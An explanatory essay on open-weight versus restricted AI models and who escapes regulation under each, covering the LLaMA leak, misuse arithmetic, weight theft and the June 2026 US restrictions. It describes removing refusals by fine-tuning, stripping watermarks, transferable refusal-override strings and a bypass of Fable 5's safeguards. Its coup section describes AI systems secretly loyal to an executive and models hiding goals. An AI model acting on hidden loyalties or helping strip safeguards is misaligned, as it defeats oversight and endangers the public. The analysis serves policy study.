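# Open-weight AI models and access policy: who can escape regulation when powerful models are released or restricted

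## What open-weight models are and why access decides whom rules can reach

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, change and run because its developer publishes its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. A closed model's weights stay with the company that trained it, and other people can use the model only through an app or a server, if at all. *AI openness*, a summary of a primer for policymakers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large general models on which others build applications) in 2025. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France publish the weights of leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, though OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025.

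Legislators care whether developers publish or withhold a powerful model's weights because that choice determines who can use the model without anyone else knowing. Once a developer publishes the weights, small groups can use them outside the law and nobody can take them back. If developers withhold them, a handful of firms and officials may control tools that everyone else can neither inspect nor replace. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risks, and no form of access removes it.

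### Weights, running a model and fine-tuning

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are made of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result. During training, software feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, measures the error in its output and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

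The expensive process of training a model produces a set of files. The largest version of LLaMA, which Meta announced in 2023, has 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Running a model (inference) does not change its weights. The computer turns a request into numbers, passes them through the model's layers and produces an answer piece by piece. This takes far less computation than training, but the biggest models still need expensive hardware. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up roughly 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, several times the memory of any single AI chip. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points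 below. More people can therefore download the biggest models than can run them. Those without enough hardware have to rent it from a cloud provider, which is again a party that rules can reach.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. This changes the model's weights, and whoever does it can keep, sell or publish the new set. A hospital might fine-tune a model on X-ray images, and a law firm might use contracts. Fine-tuning can cost very little. DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model on the outputs of another of its models for about $10,000. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove that behaviour with more training.

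Other safeguards sit outside the weights. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. When Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in autumn 2026, it claimed an average refusal rate of 96.6% on three tests with harmful requests, which it said was the highest of any open model. It also warned, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), that the protections on its own servers are not included with the weights. Teams that run the model themselves have to build their own protections.

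### The forms of access

Solaiman sorted release methods into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven. For enforcing rules, it helps to group these levels by who holds the weights and who can see what users do with them.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Who can see the use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | Google's Flamingo |
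| Vetted customers | The developer or its host | The developer or host, which also knows who the customer is | A specialised variant of Mistral Large 4, for corporate partners |
| General API or app | The developer or its host | The developer or host | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Weights for approved recipients | The developer and each recipient | Each recipient, for its own copy | LLaMA, as Meta planned it |
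| Public weights | Anyone | Whoever runs the copy | DeepSeek R1 |
| Full open source | Anyone, together with data and code | Whoever runs the copy | Switzerland's Apertus |

An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. Some developers also let customers fine-tune models through an API. OpenAI has offered this for GPT-5, and the customer gets an adapted model without receiving the weights.

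The biggest change in the table comes when the weights leave the developer's control. After that, someone other than the developer may run the model. The OECD distinguishes developers, who train models, from providers, the cloud companies that host them, and a popular open-weight model can have many providers. A good deal of open-weight use still goes through these companies. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosted models. Each host could log those requests and turn away abusers, but a user who objects can switch to another host or run a private copy without one.

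Most downloadable models are not "open source", though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, asks that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system, with its code and enough detail about the training data for others to recreate it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases in August 2026 and found none that supplied that detail about the data. Restrictive licences can also disqualify a model. Meta's Llama models restrict use and come without training code, while BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, came with its data and code but still limited what people may do with it. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls open weights without the rest "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026).

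*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that the benefits and risks of a release depend on which components the developer publishes. But who can escape a rule depends almost entirely on who has the weights, because a person who has them can run the model with freely available software. The training data would add little to that ability, though access to the data and code does affect how much an auditor can find out.

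### What the developer gives up with each copy

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, limit how many requests an account sends, close accounts, repair the model and switch it off. The usual name for this arrangement is *structured access*, a term that comes from Shevlane. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes Shevlane's idea as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

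None of these controls work on a copy that someone else runs. Requests to a private copy never reach the developer, so the developer cannot monitor them, and there is no account to ban. Rate limits, which slow down spam campaigns and automated attacks, no longer apply, so only the owner's hardware limits use. Updates are a partial exception, since the developer can publish a corrected version and many users will want it. But Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot guarantee that anyone installs the fix, whereas a host can repair a closed model for everyone at once. Products that companies have already built on the old weights also have the flaw.

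Open and closed models differ most starkly in how they can be withdrawn. In the summer of 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to take two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the same order would have shut down its own service but left every other copy running. Hosting platforms can delete a published model from their pages, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier for casual wrongdoers. It does not stop a determined person from finding a copy saved or uploaded elsewhere. Release is irreversible in the sense that a government can make the weights harder to find but cannot know that it has found every copy.

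The developer can still sue a known company that breaks the licence, and it can decide not to publish the next model.

### Whom a rule can reach

Most AI rules apply to the developer who trained the model, the host whose machines run it, the deployer who builds it into a product, or the user. Access policy determines how many of these parties there are and whether an official can find them. When a company uses a model only internally, it fills every role itself. A general API may have millions of users, but all their requests pass through a few companies that a regulator can question. When the weights are public, one person can be host, deployer and user at once without anyone else knowing.

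Companies including OpenAI and Mistral have signed the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary instrument that commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A developer can track incidents on its own service, but if someone else runs a copy of the model on their own server, the developer has to rely on the news or on that operator to learn of incidents. If the operator has also modified the model, Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be responsible for any harm.

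Many parties share and use open models. Hugging Face (2026), the main site on which developers share models, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in its review of 2025. *Open source*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, relays a newer company figure of over three million models. Many of these are small or minor variants, so the totals indicate how many parties a regulator might have to look at but are a poor measure of danger. They also don't show who is running which model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model market, relies mainly on Hugging Face's download counts and its listings of which models people built on which others. Download counts don't identify users or their purposes, and the listings omit derivatives that their makers never upload.

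Whether a short list of known model holders is easier to govern depends on how much power the regulator has over those firms and whether outsiders can check what they report. Landay objects that closed models let a few companies decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values go into the product. Outsiders can also fail to notice when the closed systems held by these same few companies malfunction or are broken into.

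### What people gain from public weights

Many of the benefits of open-weight models come from the same loss of control that worries regulators. A hospital or a defence ministry can run a model on its own premises and use it on data that it could not send to another company. Nobody else can switch off a downloaded copy, so its owner is safe from price rises, changes of terms, and orders like the one that took Anthropic's models offline. iXBT's report links the American restrictions of June 2026, which it describes as temporary, to stronger demand for European models outside the reach of export controls.

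Open weights also help researchers, who can examine a model's internal workings on their own machines, repeat experiments on a version that will not change, and test for weaknesses without the developer's permission. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make it more likely that someone will find harmful flaws, though they add that it is no guarantee. Landay notes that outsiders who have the weights but not the training data cannot study how that data shaped a model's cultural assumptions.

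People can also adapt open models for small languages and poor regions, which developers of closed models have little commercial reason to serve. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. The OECD adds that students learn more when they can take apart and retrain an advanced system, and that start-ups and smaller governments save most of the cost of developing one. Competition from open models also lowers prices for everyone else. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the same capability index and cost 60% as much.

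These gains are uneven. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and 27% of respondents named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a problem. Releasing weights also doesn't change who has the power to train new models. Landay argues that if "open" only means "downloadable", users have exchanged one set of closed laboratories for another.

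### The LLaMA leak

Access to a model may end up wider than its developer announced. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) specified a noncommercial licence and case-by-case approval "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". On 3 March a link to the full weights appeared on the message board 4chan. The files spread by BitTorrent, which passes data directly between users' computers and so has no central server to shut down. Meta sent removal requests to Hugging Face and later to the code-sharing site GitHub. Both complied, but neither could remove copies from private computers. A week after the leak the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running such models on ordinary computers.

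Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution called the outcome "the worst place of all" in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The public still had no proper access, while any malicious actor who looked for the model could get it. Meta's spokesperson defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. In a June 2023 letter, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to trace the copies. They also acknowledged that open models help research and keep a few corporations from dominating the field.

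The senators have a good case that Meta should have foreseen the leak, since every approved researcher received a complete copy and only a licence prohibited sharing it. The misuse of LLaMA that they could cite three months later was modest, mostly automated profiles and chats on the dating app Tinder. But limited misuse of a weak 2023 model offers very little reassurance about a strong one.

A developer that keeps its model's weights in-house avoids the risk of a careless recipient, but the weights can still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and they expect some of the necessary defences, such as secure hardware supply chains, to take years.

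## Work out who could escape the rules if the weights are public

Downloading a model's weights is easy, but doing harm with them also takes skill, computing power, money and a motive. Anyone setting an access policy should therefore first list the people who might use public weights outside the rules, then assess how much of these four things each already has.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts these people by their technical means. It comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. Ordinary users run a model unmodified, with ready-made software and published tricks for getting around refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can rework a whole model and build agents, which are software that lets the model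 carry out tasks by itself. The best-resourced actors match the model's original developer in expertise, data and money. Legislators also need to know what these people want, because a fraudster and a company that skips its safety checks break different rules.

| Who | Skill | Computing power | Money | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious individuals | Can install free software | A home computer or a rented chip | Under $1,000 | Curiosity, privacy, answers that a hosted model refuses |
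| Criminals | Can connect a model to other tools | Rented servers | $1,000 to $1 million | Fraud, extortion, theft |
| Organised violent groups | Often weak in AI, sometimes strong in chemistry or biology | Rented or borrowed machines | Usually under $50,000, very rarely tens of millions | Political or religious violence |
| Companies avoiding compliance | Have staff who can fine-tune and host | Their own or rented servers | An ordinary business budget | Lower costs, or a function that the rules forbid |
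| Foreign states | Can match a developer | Data centres | Over $10 million | Espionage, surveillance, war |

The boundaries are rough, especially for violent groups, whose spending varies widely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money on making the gas.

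Far more people can afford to run an open model than to train one. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on training the largest Llama 2 model, while anyone could rent the two chips needed to run it for about $4 an hour. They thought that a graduate course in machine learning would teach someone enough to fine-tune it. The largest open models now need far more hardware, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from them comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But they also point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without the team's skill.

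Companies that avoid compliance get less attention than terrorists, though their motive is ordinary. Safety updates often remove something a model could do before. Seger and colleagues note that a business that relied on the lost function gains by keeping the old version, and sometimes by not reporting its flaws. Foreign states are harder to classify. Rich states can train their own models, so public weights add most for governments that cannot. A domestic regulator has little power over either group.

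### Profiling an attacker before release

Threat-actor profiling means writing down, before testing a model, exactly whom the tests should imitate. Testers need this because the same model may help a trained biologist a lot but a beginner only a little. If one laboratory tests with students and another with specialists, their results look comparable but measure how much the model helps different groups of people.

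Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes. Each has four or five levels, which he derived from research on terrorism, biological weapons and computer security. He applies the taxonomy to two examples.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing apps | Invents methods new to the field | Runs a private model (2 of 5) | Builds tools around a model (3 of 5) |
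| Knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery | Some specific expertise (3 of 5) | Knows the concepts (2 of 5) |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Alone (1 of 5) | Five people with an informal leader (2 of 5) |
| Infrastructure | What the public can get | Large permanent facilities | A shared university laboratory (2 of 4) | Its own equipment (3 of 4) |
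| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | One to six months | One day to a week |

The researcher and the criminals could share a label such as "moderately capable", but they call for different tests. The researcher already knows the biology and could use a model to help with planning, so Zhang would recruit participants with doctorates and give them long planning tasks instead of quiz questions. The criminals lack knowledge of their targets, so he would measure how much a model speeds up their research over several sessions. He also cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when testers let them generate more text, so a low-budget test can understate what a well-funded attacker would achieve.

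He wants developers to publish these profiles in their safety policies before testing, and to explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched them. An outside auditor would then compare the profiles with the documentation. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason, to stop people from choosing the research question after seeing the results.

Developers are far from doing this. In April 2026 Zhang compared twelve developers' safety policies. The AI company Magic described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others described a "well-resourced" attacker without giving a sum, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published nothing of the kind, even though they cannot correct a mistake after release.

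The taxonomy also has gaps. Motive appears in the two stories but is not one of the six attributes, so a completed profile shows what someone could do but not how many such people exist. The taxonomy covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which leaves out a company dodging an audit. The levels are also easy to misapply. Zhang writes that his researcher has little experience beyond consumer chatbots, yet he rates this person at the second level of technical sophistication, which means running one's own model. The difference is crucial for access policy because someone at the first level still depends on a host. Zhang reports no trial in which separate teams gave the same attacker the same levels.

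### Why a few violators can defeat a rule

Most rules work even if some people break them. If 99% of drivers keep to a speed limit, the other 1% will cause some crashes, but the limit still prevents most of the harm. The central argument against publishing the weights of very powerful models is that a rule most people obey fails if a small minority can each cause large harm alone. The harm then depends much more on how many people break the rule than on what percentage obey it, and even a tiny fraction of a large population can be a lot of people.

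The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument about technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which imagines tools that would let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, he and Matthew van der Merwe argue that for any destructive act, some fraction of humanity (the "apocalyptic residual") would choose to commit it, for example out of hatred or nihilism. They leave open whether such tools are coming. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that disaster doesn't require malice, since the most reckless of many research groups can decide the outcome for everyone.

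The arithmetic is short. Suppose that N people hold a model's weights and that each has the same independent chance p of seriously misusing them in a given year. The chance that one particular holder does not is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one serious misuse is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001, or one in a thousand, the total chance is about 1% for 10 holders, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for any model, but they show that the total can be high even when the chance per person is low, if there are enough people. If p were a hundred times smaller, 100,000 holders would bring the total back to 63%. Limiting the weights to ten firms would keep the total low, but it would give those firms power over everyone else.

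The risk of serious misuse grows with time as it does with the number of holders. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, by the physician John Sotos (2017), uses this model to estimate how long a civilisation can last once many of its members are able to end it. It raises (1 − p) to the number of holders multiplied by the number of years. With p = 0.001, ten holders take about 69 years to reach an even chance of at least one serious misuse, and 1,000 holders take about eight months.

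The argument applies only to harms that one person or a small group can cause alone and that are too big to absorb. It doesn't apply to spam or ordinary fraud, because each offender does limited damage, so a rule that stops 99% of them is a good one.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

Holders are not independent, because they all have the same model, and it either can or cannot really help with an attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it can, in which case each holder's p is 0.01, and that otherwise p is 0. The average p is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one misuse among 1,000 holders is about 10%, down from 63% if they were independent. Differences between people raise the chance instead. If 999 holders would never misuse the model and one certainly will, the average p is again 0.001, but misuse is certain.

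*Safety Cases* (2024) discusses the same formula for many AI systems running at once, and calls it naive partly because developers may notice a failed attempt and respond. People can respond to human attackers too, since police can arrest one and engineers can fix the flaw he tried to use. But if the weights are public, the developer cannot take the model away from the next person who tries.

Most holders also lack the other things that an attack requires. Sotos counts only people with the "full stack", who can make or obtain a weapon and also deliver it. By that standard he counts about two holders for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although weapon designs are comparatively well known. If only one in a hundred of the 1,000 holders has a suitable laboratory, the materials and the practical skill, the formula should use ten holders, and the risk falls back to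 1%. Zhang cites research on past weapons programmes that were held back by a lack of hands-on knowledge, which people cannot get from instructions.

How reassuring this is depends on the type of attack. A later paper by Sotos, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), argues that software can make biotechnology easier to use and so increase the number of people capable of an attack. A cyberattacker may need little besides the model. Seger and colleagues point out that a few answers from a model might be enough to find a critical flaw in a piece of infrastructure. A government should therefore estimate the number of capable holders separately for each kind of harm, and expect that attackers' lack of other means will protect it better against a biological attack than against a cyberattack.

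Closed services are also misused, so the risk without publication isn't zero. Seger and colleagues acknowledge this, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. A popular API can easily have more users than an open model has private holders, so publishing the weights may not raise N compared with an API. It does raise p, because a private holder escapes the controls of a hosted service. Vetted access, by contrast, lowers N. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls publication the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse.

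### The 2023 case for caution and the replies to it

Seger and colleagues granted that open-source software has done much good, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. But they claimed that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least initially. Such models might help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and anyone with the weights could add new dangerous abilities through further training. Seger and colleagues also argued that developers could deliver many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving auditors special access. They wanted developers to assess both the model itself and what other people could turn it into, and governments to enforce this where the stakes were high enough.

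Much of the case depends on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software it usually helps defenders, because attackers would probably have found the flaws anyway, programmers can often fix them completely, and automatic updates deliver the fixes. Seger and colleagues, who draw on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, expect the balance to shift toward attackers for advanced AI. They argue that researchers understand too little of a model's inner workings to locate many faults, that fixes tend to be partial, and that nobody can make users install them. Flaws in open models can also expose closed ones. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that override a model's refusals, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues still call their conclusion tentative, because the balance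 varies with the model and its use.

The best-known reply comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who found in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that existing research could not establish how much risk public weights add to what people can already do. They traced part of the disagreement to studies that covered different parts of the problem under different assumptions. In terms of the formula, nobody had shown how much publication changes p. This is a serious objection to confident claims that the danger is large, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

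Another reply is that defenders get the model too. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders can adapt it and run it on their own machines to look for weaknesses and respond to attacks faster, without relying on a few closed providers. They say the effect on overall risk depends on whether defences improve faster than models improve and attackers obtain them. Zhang is doubtful about computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once but a defender has to protect every point of entry. He cites an early poll of experts that leans towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

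Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal and supports open weights, objects to the remedy. In *Responsibility follows control*, on his site dri.es, he says that a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A ban that just sends users to another country's models fails the second condition. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached the catastrophic level. By his account, Seger and colleagues look early in having advised readers in 2023 to assume that the next generation of models might be dangerous enough. He shares their view of where the technology is going, though, and thinks it is only a matter of time before a model reaches that level.

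The main disagreement is over who must produce the evidence before a release. Seger and colleagues want the developer to assess the risk before publishing, while Buytaert wants the government to prove the danger before it stops anyone. When the evidence is as thin as Kapoor and colleagues found it, the choice of who must produce it largely determines whether a model is released.

### Breaking a rule and falling outside its reach

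People with public weights can escape the law in two ways, and legislators need a different remedy for each. Someone who uses a private copy to defraud pensioners has committed fraud, just as if he had written the letters by hand. The police lose one source of evidence, because no host has a record of his requests, but they can still get evidence from the victims, the payments and his computer. Buytaert compares this with Drupal, whose code anyone can copy. If a site owner uses it to run a fraudulent website, the owner is responsible, not the Drupal project.

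A duty to watch for abuse and suspend abusers' accounts works differently, because only a developer or host can carry it out. If someone runs the model privately, the developer can't do either, and the user hasn't broken the duty because it never applied to them. The protection the legislature wanted is then lost, even though everyone may be acting lawfully.

Labels on AI-generated content show how a rule can move from one category to the other. A company that serves a model through an API can add a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the output as artificial. Tse and colleagues explain that someone with the weights can run the model without the labelling software, or remove a built-in watermark by fine-tuning. If the law requires only providers to label, a person who does this for private use may not have broken any rule. If a legislature extended the duty to users, removing the label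 would be an offence, but offenders would be hard to catch because a fake video without a label carries little trace of who made it.

Whether a company can escape the rules depends mostly on how the law is worded. Suppose a firm screens job applicants with a model and the law requires checks for discrimination. If the duty falls on developers and hosts, the firm can escape it by running an open model on its own servers. If the duty falls on whoever uses a model to make hiring decisions, the firm remains bound. It could still break the rule, but the rule could be enforced because the firm has an address, employees who may complain and records that an inspector can demand.

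Better wording would do much less to stop the people in the many-holders argument. An offence that applies to users deters those who expect to be caught and care about the punishment, and a person planning mass murder may do neither. Punishment also comes after the harm. Buytaert wants publication to remain the default, with duties on everyone who controls part of the process, but he accepts that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control.

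## Work out who could escape the rules if access is restricted

When a developer keeps a model's weights to itself, almost everyone else has to use the model on the developer's terms. The few who set those terms or find a way around them might then escape the rules. The developer's leaders can run the model without its safeguards, and so can any employee with enough access to the developer's computers. Favoured customers may get a version that refuses less. A government that decides who may use the model might favour its friends, or give no reasons for its choices. A thief who copies the weights can use the model as freely as if it were public.

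These people are far fewer than the potential downloaders of a public model, so the many-holders argument is weaker here. But each of them could do more, because nobody outside the group has a comparable model. Enforcement also depends on some of them, because regulators learn about incidents mostly from the developer, and the public relies on the government to supervise the developer.

### How an exclusive model leads to influence over the rules

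The process begins when one organisation has a capability that others lack. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Everyone else got Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 gave degraded answers to questions about building powerful AI. There may be safety reasons for such a limit, but it also holds back competitors, and a developer can lift it for its own staff.

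Other people then come to depend on the model. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded an AI music company, said in a story published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that he only noticed how much he relied on Fable 5 when it disappeared, and he compared it to a drug. Customers who rely on a model this much, including a government that runs its tax office on a closed one, find it hard to refuse new terms.

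A developer is harder to check when outsiders depend on it. An auditor can examine a closed model only as far as the developer or the law allows. Customers who fear losing access have a reason not to complain about the developer, and a regulator without equally skilled staff may have to trust the developer's own tests.

This gives the developer influence over the rules. Officials ask for its advice because it knows the most about its models, and it can recommend standards that it already meets. If the resulting rules burden its competitors more, its lead grows and the process repeats. This isn't inevitable, because customers can switch to a rival with an equally good model, and a legislature can give auditors access without the developer's consent. An official who controls access is in a stronger position than any company, because they can apply the rules directly instead of lobbying for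 them.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that very advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies that build the best models.

The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can ignore orders and workers can strike. If machines could do all of these people's jobs, a ruler would no longer need anyone's cooperation. He could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.

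A company's chief executive might do the same thing secretly. He could tell the company's AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would then build the same loyalty into their successors, and eventually an army could buy some of them. Researchers have already demonstrated models that hide a goal until they can act on it. A few executives or officials could also reserve the best systems for themselves, perhaps by citing security, and use them to hack, design weapons and plan a conventional coup.

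Davidson and colleagues estimate how much help such people would have by dividing the computing power that the largest AI company might own in 2030 by that of one human brain. They put the company's at about 10^23 operations per second and use estimates for the brain that range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between one million and ten billion of them at once. The estimate is uncertain, but even one million is more than the number of soldiers in most armies.

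Davidson and colleagues' argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, which they considered far beyond existing systems in April 2025. An AI system's loyalty, hidden or open, would matter only once governments and armies had handed important work to AI. They also make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, so a legislator still has to judge how likely anyone is to try.

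They want developers to share capabilities with several independent parties, train models to refuse to help with coups, look for hidden loyalties, and secure their systems even against their own senior executives. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to avoid a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. These remedies stop short of publishing the weights, which would give more people access to a strong model but would also let a general plotting a coup remove its refusals without anyone's permission. On this account, the best protection against a coup is for many institutions to have access to models whose safeguards none of them can remove alone.

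### The thief with the only outside copy

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the same controls as someone who downloads a public model. But when a model is public, defenders have it too, and they know that attackers have it. They may not know about a theft, and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to hide one.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, treats the weights as the most valuable thing a thief could take, because they contain the results of the developer's spending on data, computing power and research. The study identifies 38 ways to attack, estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, and defines five levels of security, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it.

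In the talk *Security*, Thiergart describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and level 5 as protection for a state's top target. She estimates that most leading laboratories are finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This is her own estimate because the companies don't publish the information. If it is roughly right, a determined state could probably steal most closed models, which agrees with the doubts that Bengio and colleagues report about data centres. Restricting access would then still leave the developer, its customers and possibly a few intelligence services with access.

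A thief might also steal the methods for making a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. These methods are harder to guard than weights because they are in researchers' heads, messages and code, and an employee might give one away in a casual conversation. Experts consulted for the paper considered it highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability to spy through people or exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures.

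The main way to protect a project's secrets is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest security levels, this means isolated buildings, limits on researchers' travel and vetting to government standards. A company may need the state's help with some of these. Such measures can worsen the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. If only a few people know what a project is doing, fewer people can report that their chief executive is misusing it, and a company that needs the state to protect its secrets is less likely to refuse the state's requests. A regulator who demands strong secrecy should therefore also put someone independent inside the secure area.

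### The American restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to a closed model. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order barred compulsory licences for releasing models. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its new models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law to impose a different kind of licence.

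Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes the letter, based on a copy that Bloomberg saw. Lutnick told Anthropic not to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Under export-control law, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

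A rule that restricts access for some people can require companies to identify all their users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it first failed at 9:59 that evening, less than five hours after the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers might both need controls to determine users' nationality.

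According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, and the government published no evidence of its own. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, which would be a stronger reason to act. Outsiders cannot tell which concern led to the order.

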